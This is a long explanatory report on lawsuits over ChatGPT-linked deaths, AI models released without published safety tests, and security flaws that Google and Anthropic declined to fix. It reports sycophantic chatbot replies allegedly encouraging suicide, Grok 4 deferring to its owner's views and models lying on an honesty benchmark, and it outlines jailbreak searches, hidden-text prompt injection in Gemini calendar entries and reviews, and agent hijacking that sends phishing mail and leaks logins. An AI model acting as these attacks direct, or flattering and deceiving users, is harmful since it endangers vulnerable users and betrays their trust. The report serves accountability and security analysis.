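Early in 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved bringing twelve similar suits against OpenAI before one judge in California, and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The motion that led to his order described eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which reproduces the motion's summary, notes that four of the families, not including the Raines, also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If they prove that, they may not need to prove separately that the company was careless.

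By June the coordinated group had grown to at least 18 suits. Lawyers filed three more in San Francisco in October, one for the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two for people who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

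### The states' suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit also names Altman as a defendant and alleges that the company hid serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to children and vulnerable people. Like the families, Florida relies on product liability and failure to warn (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). OpenAI responded that it had "industry-leading protections and policies" in place (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

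On 14 October eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits' common theory that OpenAI advertised a safe product while its design choices put children and other vulnerable people in danger. The states rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead customers. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or safety of the community at large. Nebraska adds a claim under its law on online design for children.

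The states allege that OpenAI deceived people in part by leading them to think ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing, while the company undermined safety for profit, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Some of the complaints also cite hacking by OpenAI's agents, the subject of California's separate suit.

All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. Some want the company to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Arkansas goes furthest, asking the court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards (TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*). No court has yet ruled on whether any of the nine states is right.

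OpenAI says ChatGPT is intended for people aged 13 and over, and that users under 18 need a parent's permission. It points to its safeguards for teenagers, reminders to take a break, and outside experts who review the model's behaviour. It also says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). But the lawsuits are largely about the few who talk to it for hours, and the average is little evidence about them.

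OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then. This could weaken their case for a court order, though a court could still impose penalties for past conduct. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

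### OpenAI's defence in court

In its answer to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed his misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's broader defences are clearest in suits over two shootings. Families and public bodies have brought 41 claims over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. They say two OpenAI employees had reviewed the killer's account months earlier, found a credible threat and recommended telling the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it, because it judged the case to be below its threshold for reporting. In November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the claims. It argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that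 ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The judge has scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the case to Canada.

The company had made a similar argument in October, in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It denied responsibility for a criminal's use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

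If ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims could fail, because strict liability covers products. Negligence claims do not depend on the distinction in the same way. The closest precedent is a case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, which lawyers read differently. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular features of its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defence's side, says the question remained open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case offers the Raines some help but does not set a firm rule.

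Lawsuits over social media suggest how courts may handle the free speech argument. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a young user. The judge distinguished a platform's content, which the law protects strongly, from its design. That line is harder to draw for a chatbot, because sycophancy reaches a user only as words, while an endless feed of videos can keep a child awake whatever the videos show. The families can reply that choosing a reward signal is a design decision, and OpenAI has described how its choice of signals made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

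### What plaintiffs must show about causation

A family that proved OpenAI tested GPT-4o hastily would still have to prove that the haste caused the death. They would have to show that fuller testing would probably have revealed the dangerous behaviour, that OpenAI would then have fixed the model, delayed it or warned users, and that the change would have made a real difference to the person who died.

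The Post's story is weaker evidence for the earliest of those steps than it may appear, because the tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI might have learned nothing from a month of the same tests about how GPT-4o talks to a lonely teenager over half a year. The families need evidence that OpenAI dropped or shortened other tests, or that a careful company would have run tests that OpenAI never planned.

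OpenAI's account of the 2025 update may help the families more. The company has acknowledged that as late as April 2025 it had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had already discussed the risk. That bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and whether it checked for it. The update itself is unlikely to have caused the deaths that the families describe in most detail. Adam Raine died two weeks before it, and Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old in Montreal whose mother is suing, died in July 2025, two months after OpenAI withdrew it.

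The remaining steps depend on each person's history. Carrier's mother says her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times starting in January 2024, so some of those conversations may predate GPT-4o. OpenAI could argue that her distress had other causes. Her mother could reply that the model made it worse. A partial cause can be enough, as it was for the Tesla jury. Courts have also often treated suicide as a person's own act, which can break the chain of causation, though they make exceptions.

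Showing that a chatbot caused one death may also not show that it caused another. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let the case over his death continue alongside the state case over hers. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot's conduct caused either death, but reasoned that the two questions were not necessarily the same, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

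Social media companies argue that any harm came from what other users posted, as Batt (2026) explains in *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity*. That argument is harder for OpenAI to make because ChatGPT's replies come from its own model.

The states can avoid some of this with their deception claims, for which they generally have to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers, but don't have to prove why a particular person died. Their public nuisance claims are harder because they must connect the company's conduct to harm across the community. Showing that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week in May 2024 isn't enough to prove deception, because the company did test the model before releasing it. The states have to identify what OpenAI told the public about its testing and show that the statement was false or misleading.

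## Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1: models released without published safety tests

Both sides in the GPT-4o lawsuits agree that safety tests took place and can argue about them. Three other prominent models came out in 2025 without published test results for outsiders to examine. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published a short model card about three weeks after releasing the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card, though one of its advisers said the company had run tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1, but it let anyone download the model, so outsiders could test it themselves.

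### What Google and xAI had promised

In July 2023 Google and other leading AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. They pledged to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the current state of the art. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, each report was supposed to cover:

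- the safety evaluations the company had run, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it could responsibly publish them
- limitations serious enough to affect what people should use the model for
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, or red-teaming, of whether the model was fit to release

That October, Google also agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct, which includes a more general promise to report publicly what its advanced systems can and cannot do.

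The commitments that developers made in Seoul in May 2024 are broader but have wider exceptions. Signatories promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about how they assess risks and what they find. A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share those details with its home government. Signatories also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics take part in their risk assessments.

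xAI had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments but did sign the Seoul ones, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). None of the reporting on either set of commitments names DeepSeek as a signatory, so R1 probably broke no promise, however little DeepSeek published.

The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline for a report, so a company that publishes late can deny, as Google did, that it broke its promise.

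### Gemini 2.5 Pro: tested, according to Google

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the report. Fortune had also asked whether the British and US government testing institutes had examined the model, since the British institute had examined earlier Gemini models. Google did not answer that question in its statement.

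According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the release "experimental" and had been among the first to propose model cards, in 2019. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models that it thinks have left the experimental stage, and that it keeps some safety findings for a separate audit.

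The argument has some merit, because a developer may change a preview model within weeks, and a long report on the early version would soon be out of date. But the danger from a model depends on what it can do and who can use it, whatever its developer calls the release. The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro through two Google services, with some limits, and Google was also making it widely available to American college students. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that the commitments clearly covered the model, because Google had announced it as state of the art on many benchmarks.

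OpenAI made a similar argument that spring when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. Yet OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had judged to be below its danger thresholds. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) points out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

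Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is six pages long and dated 16 April. In its opening paragraph, Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". So three weeks after the launch, the public still had no detailed results on the risks that worried critics most.

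Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even when it published the card. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model. Google's statement of 2 April favours the second explanation, but the company had not said which risks it had tested for. Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family. Developers often retrain a model for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave very differently from the one in the report.

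Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments. When Google updated the card on 9 May, the opening paragraph no longer mentioned separate reports on dangerous capabilities, but it did say the company might add new evaluations to model cards from time to time. Google may have dropped the separate reports or decided to put the results in the card.

Google was willing to wait before releasing Deep Think, a reasoning mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before it answers. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because the mode was "defining the frontier". It had described 2.5 Pro itself in nearly the same terms when it launched the model.

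In August 2025, a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that their letter asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every future release. These changes would close two gaps that Google had relied on. It could no longer treat a publicly available model as experimental, and publishing a report late would break a commitment.

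Google departed from the purpose of the White House pledge, since people used the model for three weeks with no report to consult. It is less clear whether Google broke the pledge's wording, because the pledge had no deadline and Google did eventually publish a model card. The card's lack of detail is a stronger complaint than its lateness, because the pledge specifically lists dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming results, and Bankston found key results of that kind missing. Google could argue that the pledge lets it withhold what it can't responsibly publish, but it defended the delay by citing the stage of the release, not any danger in the results. Nolan and Kahn thought that Google's silence about government testing might violate its Seoul commitments. That seems a weaker charge, since a company can fail to answer a reporter and still provide an explanation elsewhere.

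A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google released an updated Deep Think. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Deep Think had been running on this new model. The inference is plausible,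 though Google has not confirmed it. Either way, Google had again released a model without publishing all of its safety tests.

### Grok 4: tested, according to an adviser

When Nolan reported on Grok 4 on 17 July 2025, xAI had published no system card for it or for earlier versions of Grok. The company did not answer questions about whether a card existed or would be published.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, denied that xAI had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results.

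Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. He wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results warranted more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but developers publish system cards to answer such questions. Hendrycks was in a position to know that tests had happened, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve him. Without the results, though, readers could not tell from his statement how thorough the tests were or whether they had found anything alarming.

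Marks also noted that, after release, users had noticed Grok 4 sometimes searching for Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI explained that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a meme in which an earlier version of Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". That earlier version had praised Hitler days before, and xAI had apologised. The company changed Grok 4's prompts and published the details.

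Tests for dangerous capabilities would probably not have caught either problem, just as OpenAI's tests for malicious use did not catch the sycophancy in GPT-4o. To find these problems, xAI would have had to ask Grok 4 ordinary questions about itself and politics, and look at how it reached its answers. A system card would have let outsiders see whether anyone had done that before the launch.

In mid-July, Grok 4 looked like a clearer breach of the Seoul commitments than Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI had promised to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes, but had so far offered only a post by an adviser. The commitments' exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive details might have excused some gaps, but xAI did not invoke them, and they would hardly justify publishing nothing.

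xAI did later publish a model card for Grok 4, dated 20 August 2025, which reported results of safety evaluations. Like Google, it had released the model first and the results afterwards.

xAI published a fuller safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. According to Gallagher, the February draft consisted largely of placeholders. The August version clearly ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

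A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on that measure. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. People who use a model only to write code may care little about whether it lies in conversation, so xAI's position is not absurd. But if xAI wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one into the framework a week earlier. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison makes sense only if it is a rate of lying.)

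### DeepSeek R1: what outsiders measured

R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared the safety reporting of several developers and found no reported safety evaluation for R1. Other developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had published little more. Alibaba had reported only basic tests of its safeguards for Qwen-2.5. Meta said it had tested whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but described the results in one vague sentence.

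DeepSeek may have run tests that it didn't report. Outsiders could test only the finished model, and researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a first attempt at this on 31 January.

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automatic program searched for a wording of each request that would get past the model's refusals. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the successful attacks. The assessment cost less than $50. ITPro lists five comparison models: Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and o1-preview from OpenAI.

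The program found a successful attack on R1 for all 50 requests. The attack success rate was 26% for o1 and ranged from 36% to 96% for the other models, according to SecurityWeek.

R1's 100% failure rate made headlines, but at least one well-known American model failed on 48 of the 50 requests. With a sample this small, that difference means very little, since a model that blocked 6% of such attacks would still fail all 50 about one time in twenty. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be due to chance. The test therefore supports the claim that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1, the best-protected model, but not that it was uniquely bad.

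Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened the model's safety. The test could not establish that, because the researchers did not compare R1 with a version trained in another way. DeepSeek may instead have put little effort into training R1 to refuse harmful requests. Cisco has a commercial interest in the findings, since it sells a product that tests AI systems by a similar method, and its article recommended that businesses buy outside protection.

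### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a much larger evaluation. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

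To assess security, CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email) by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. In CAISI's simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI also used a common jailbreaking technique to put openly malicious requests to the models. The table shows the main results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

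| Measure | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows hijackers' instructions | 12 times higher on average (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives repeated | 4 times as many | Baseline |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks solved | Best model: V3.1 | Best model solved over 20% more |

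R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI's 94% is not directly comparable with Cisco's 100%, because CAISI used one known technique, while Cisco's program kept trying new wordings for each request. Still, the two groups found the same weakness with different methods, and CAISI found it in an updated version of R1.

The weakness mattered more as more people adopted DeepSeek's models. By CAISI's count, downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January. An email assistant built on R1-0528 would also have been susceptible to hijacking, and the business that built it might not have known, because DeepSeek had published no test showing the weakness.

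### Whether the evaluator was neutral

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI also lists among its tasks representing US interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards, which gives it a reason to make Chinese models look bad.

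Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford has an interest in the matter, because he makes AI models without refusals. He complains that outsiders can't check CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. He also says that CAISI left out other open models, which generally have fewer layers of protection, and so blamed DeepSeek for a problem they all share. This last complaint is wrong as stated, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But one American open model isn't much of a comparison, and NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the US models.

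Hartford makes a fair distinction between DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to servers in China, and a downloaded copy, which sends nothing. Talk of a national security risk can easily blur the two. But a downloaded copy is just as easy to jailbreak or hijack, and Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak, which he attributes to lower spending on safety training.

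CAISI's motives are a good reason to distrust Lutnick's conclusions and the choice of what to compare, but less reason to distrust the jailbreak rate, because anyone can download R1-0528, apply a known jailbreak and count how many requests it answers. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found, for example, that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

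### DeepSeek's later reporting and the 2026 evaluations

DeepSeek eventually published safety results for R1 in a paper in *Nature*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a website of *Nature*'s publisher, calls the paper's safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static, meaning the prompts stayed the same whatever the model answered. Cisco's program, which kept changing its wording, had gotten past R1's safeguards every time. The commentary also faults the paper for not discussing who is responsible when the model produces harmful content.

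CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro measured capability and cost but not safeguards. Its results still bear on how far to trust a developer's own figures. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek's figures overstated V4 Pro's capability, but a developer that wanted to show its model was below a danger threshold would have an incentive to understate it, and would be just as free to choose which benchmarks to report.

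Two months later, CAISI tested V4's safeguards for comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese company's model. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, including V4. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than those models, but still much more often than the American ones. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so it, like DeepSeek, had left such tests to others.

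CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without any. This reflects what a user gets in each case, but it means CAISI compared the American companies' services with the Chinese models alone. DeepSeek's own online service might have done better or worse.

Refusal tests are also of limited use for open-weight models. As CAISI acknowledges, people who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals, so a test with clever prompts shows only the least effort that misuse would take. For R1, the more important unknown was how much the model could help somebody build a weapon once its refusals were gone. Cisco's test did not measure this, because it checked whether R1 complied, not whether its instructions would work. Developers can't reliably take back published weights, so they need to know this before release.

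### From promises to binding rules

Bankston concluded from the Gemini episode that if companies could not keep even their own basic promises, lawmakers would have to write and enforce transparency requirements. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice places similar obligations on the companies that sign it, according to Gallagher.

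Such a rule would be easier to apply to some of these cases than others. xAI set a limit of 50% and released a model that scored 71.9%, so a regulator could enforce that limit and examine xAI's excuse. With Google's updated Deep Think, the dispute would be over what counts as a "material increase in performance", though a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial. A regulator couldn't apply the rule to R1 until DeepSeek had a framework.

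Gallagher objects that these rules let companies decide what their frameworks contain and check their own compliance. A developer that saw xAI's trouble with its MASK threshold might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish a number.

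## Security flaws reported to AI companies and left unfixed

Cisco and CAISI measured how often attacks on DeepSeek's models succeeded. Other outside testers look for a single flaw in a product and report it privately so the company can fix it. Google received such a report about its assistant Gemini in September 2025, and Anthropic received one in January 2026 about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Neither company disputed the reported behavior, but both declined to change it.

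### How a private report becomes a fix

Security researchers and software vendors follow a process called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor confirms and repairs it, and both publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. Secrecy makes attackers less likely to use the flaw before a fix exists, and the deadline discourages the vendor from delaying the repair. A published flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that customers can check for flaws in the software they run.

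The security company Tenable (2025) told Google on 4 April 2025 that Gemini could leak stored information about a user, such as their name, location and past activities. Google confirmed receipt the next day, filed a bug with the product team on 8 April and paid Tenable a reward on 10 April. It also withdrew the vulnerable version of the model.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Policy*, whoever receives a report about one of the official software kits checks whether the kits for other programming languages share the flaw, so that all the fixes can be released together. In October 2026, the project disclosed five flaws in its TypeScript kit and released patches for all of them. But KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) warns that three of the patches do nothing until developers who use the kit also change their own code or settings. So even when a vendor patches its own software, the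 fix may depend on other developers.

### Why AI assistants strain the routine

A patch can remove an ordinary software flaw, which is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code, but no single patch removes an AI assistant's weakness to prompt injection, the kind of hijacking that CAISI tested. Assistants are open to it because they read emails, web pages and calendar entries written by strangers. Developers can train a model to resist it, filter what the model reads and limit what the model may do, but nobody has a complete fix.

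In July 2025 the security group 0din showed that hidden text in an email could make the summary written by Google's Gemini falsely warn users that someone had broken into their account. Similar attacks on Gemini dated from 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware. Google then invested in defences against malicious calendar invitations, which researchers at another security company had demonstrated. One of those researchers later tested the new defences and got past them. SafeBreach (2026) reports that Google has since updated its filters again.

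With a weakness like this, a vendor has to decide whether each report describes a new flaw or another example of a known limitation. If it decides the report describes a known limitation, it has nothing to patch, and a researcher who disagrees can do little except go public. The vendor is then in a similar position to a developer that reinterprets its safety framework.

### Hidden text in Gemini

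Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at FireTail, which sells monitoring for AI systems, discovered that Gemini read text that people couldn't see on their screens. FireTail reported the finding to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines and Cyber Security News.

In his notes, *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni describes a calendar entry titled "Meeting" that Gemini read out as an optional meeting. He could also change the organiser, description and link that Gemini gave the user. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation first. Hidden text in a product review could also make Gemini's summary recommend a scam website that didn't appear in the visible review.

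Google told FireTail that it would take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasons, as relayed by FireTail: the attack "can only result in social engineering", and a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Social engineering means tricking a person rather than breaking into a machine. The press had reported the story by 8 October, and Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted the reply as leaving users to protect themselves.

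Google had a point, because FireTail's demonstrations work by getting someone to believe something false or follow a bad link, and scammers do that every day with visible text. Blocking one way of hiding text would also leave other ways to hide it.

A person can check a visible lie by looking at the sender's address or noticing odd wording. In FireTail's examples, the visible text is harmless and the false version comes from an assistant the user trusts, so telling users to be careful achieves very little. Google could also have acted, since FireTail found that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot appeared to filter out the hidden text. Grok and DeepSeek had the same weakness as Gemini. Amazon's security engineers had published advice to treat such protections as fundamental.

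Google has also acted on reports that involved tricking people. Tenable's demonstration appears to have relied on a user clicking a link. The effects in SafeBreach's report included faked messages from trusted contacts, but also control of smart-home devices. Perhaps Google prioritizes fixing flaws that let attackers steal data or make Gemini take actions over those that only make it produce false statements. That order would be sensible, but it doesn't explain why Google left a flaw unfixed when three competitors had apparently fixed it.

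FireTail (2026) tested a closely related way of hiding text in January 2026. It worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. Neither this test nor Google's later filter updates establish whether Google has fixed the original flaw.

### The command that MCP does not check

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. It lets a developer connect a model to, say, a company database through a ready-made program called an MCP server. The server often runs on the same computer as the AI application, and the application starts it by running a command from the application's settings. Anthropic's official software kits run that command without checking what it does.

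OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that the design choice is dangerous because many applications let outsiders influence the settings. They can then run their own commands on the machine, and may reach its databases, passwords and chat histories. OX says it ran commands on six live services and placed a malicious test program in 9 of the 11 MCP marketplaces it tried.

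OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April. OX says that in between, it repeatedly proposed changes, which Anthropic declined, and that Anthropic did not object when OX then said it would publish. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes OX's full report and gives the replies of Anthropic and four other vendors.

| Vendor | Product | Reply, as OX reports it |
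|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MCP | The behaviour is intended and is "a secure default" |
| LangChain | Toolkit for AI applications | The application's author must check untrusted input |
| FastMCP | Toolkit for MCP servers | Not a vulnerability, because MCP's specification works this way |
| Google | Gemini-CLI, a coding assistant | A known issue, with no fix planned in the near term |
| Cursor | Code editor | Intended, because the user must approve the change |

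These replies are as reported by OX, the vendors' critic, but MCP's security policy supports its account of Anthropic's position. The policy states that anyone who runs a malicious server has already let it run code, and that the local connection "is not a sandbox". However, that passage is about an application and its server attacking each other, while OX's main complaint is about a third party who can choose what the application starts.

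### Who should check it

Anthropic's position is reasonable within limits. This part of MCP is meant to start programs, and a command that is harmless when typed by the computer's owner can be harmful when it comes from a stranger. The application's developer knows where the settings came from, but Anthropic's kit cannot determine this. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's strongest technical argument is that filtering commands would either break the connection or move the harmful part somewhere else. Developers can also prevent these attacks. GitHub's installation was an exception to OX's otherwise successful attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*.

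OX replies that one change to the official kits would protect every application built on them, while advice only protects those whose developers follow it correctly. It proposed four changes:

- run only programs declared in advance, in place of arbitrary commands
- block high-risk commands by default
- make developers switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before settings can vary
- require marketplaces to verify who made each server

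OX's best evidence comes from Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers had filtered commands, as Anthropic expects developers to do, but OX got around the filter in one step. This weakens the case for leaving the problem to developers. It also complicates OX's argument, because a filter built into Anthropic's kits might fail in the same way.

The dangerous mode is harder to argue against. Anthropic's argument about filtering doesn't apply to it, because it wouldn't have to recognise harmful commands. It would only require developers to decide whether to take the risk, though some existing applications would break until somebody changed them.

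The MCP project had already dealt with part of the danger. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed that applications with one-click installation must show users the exact command and get their consent, a rule the project has since adopted. The rule helps people at their own computers, although Delimarsky acknowledges that they may approve a malicious command anyway. It does much less for a website whose visitors can alter the settings, because the visitor giving consent may be the attacker.

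Responsibility is more divided with MCP than with Gemini. Gemini's users could not see the hidden text, and Google could have filtered it. A developer who uses MCP and lets strangers choose commands has made a serious mistake, but Anthropic could have made that mistake harder to make.

### What the security firms gain

FireTail and OX both sell protection against the problems they publicised. FireTail built a detector for hidden text and, in its January post, told organisations not to rely on the security of other companies' models. OX added MCP checks to its products, and in April it published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* beneath an advertisement for a webinar on "Anthropic's MCP Failure". The flyingpenguin post also ends with a recommendation for its author's own security tool.

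This is why OX's figures need careful reading. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers through a search engine for internet-connected machines and estimated that there were up to 200,000 in all. OX Security's marketing sheet, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, presents this upper limit as a minimum, "200K+ exposed servers".

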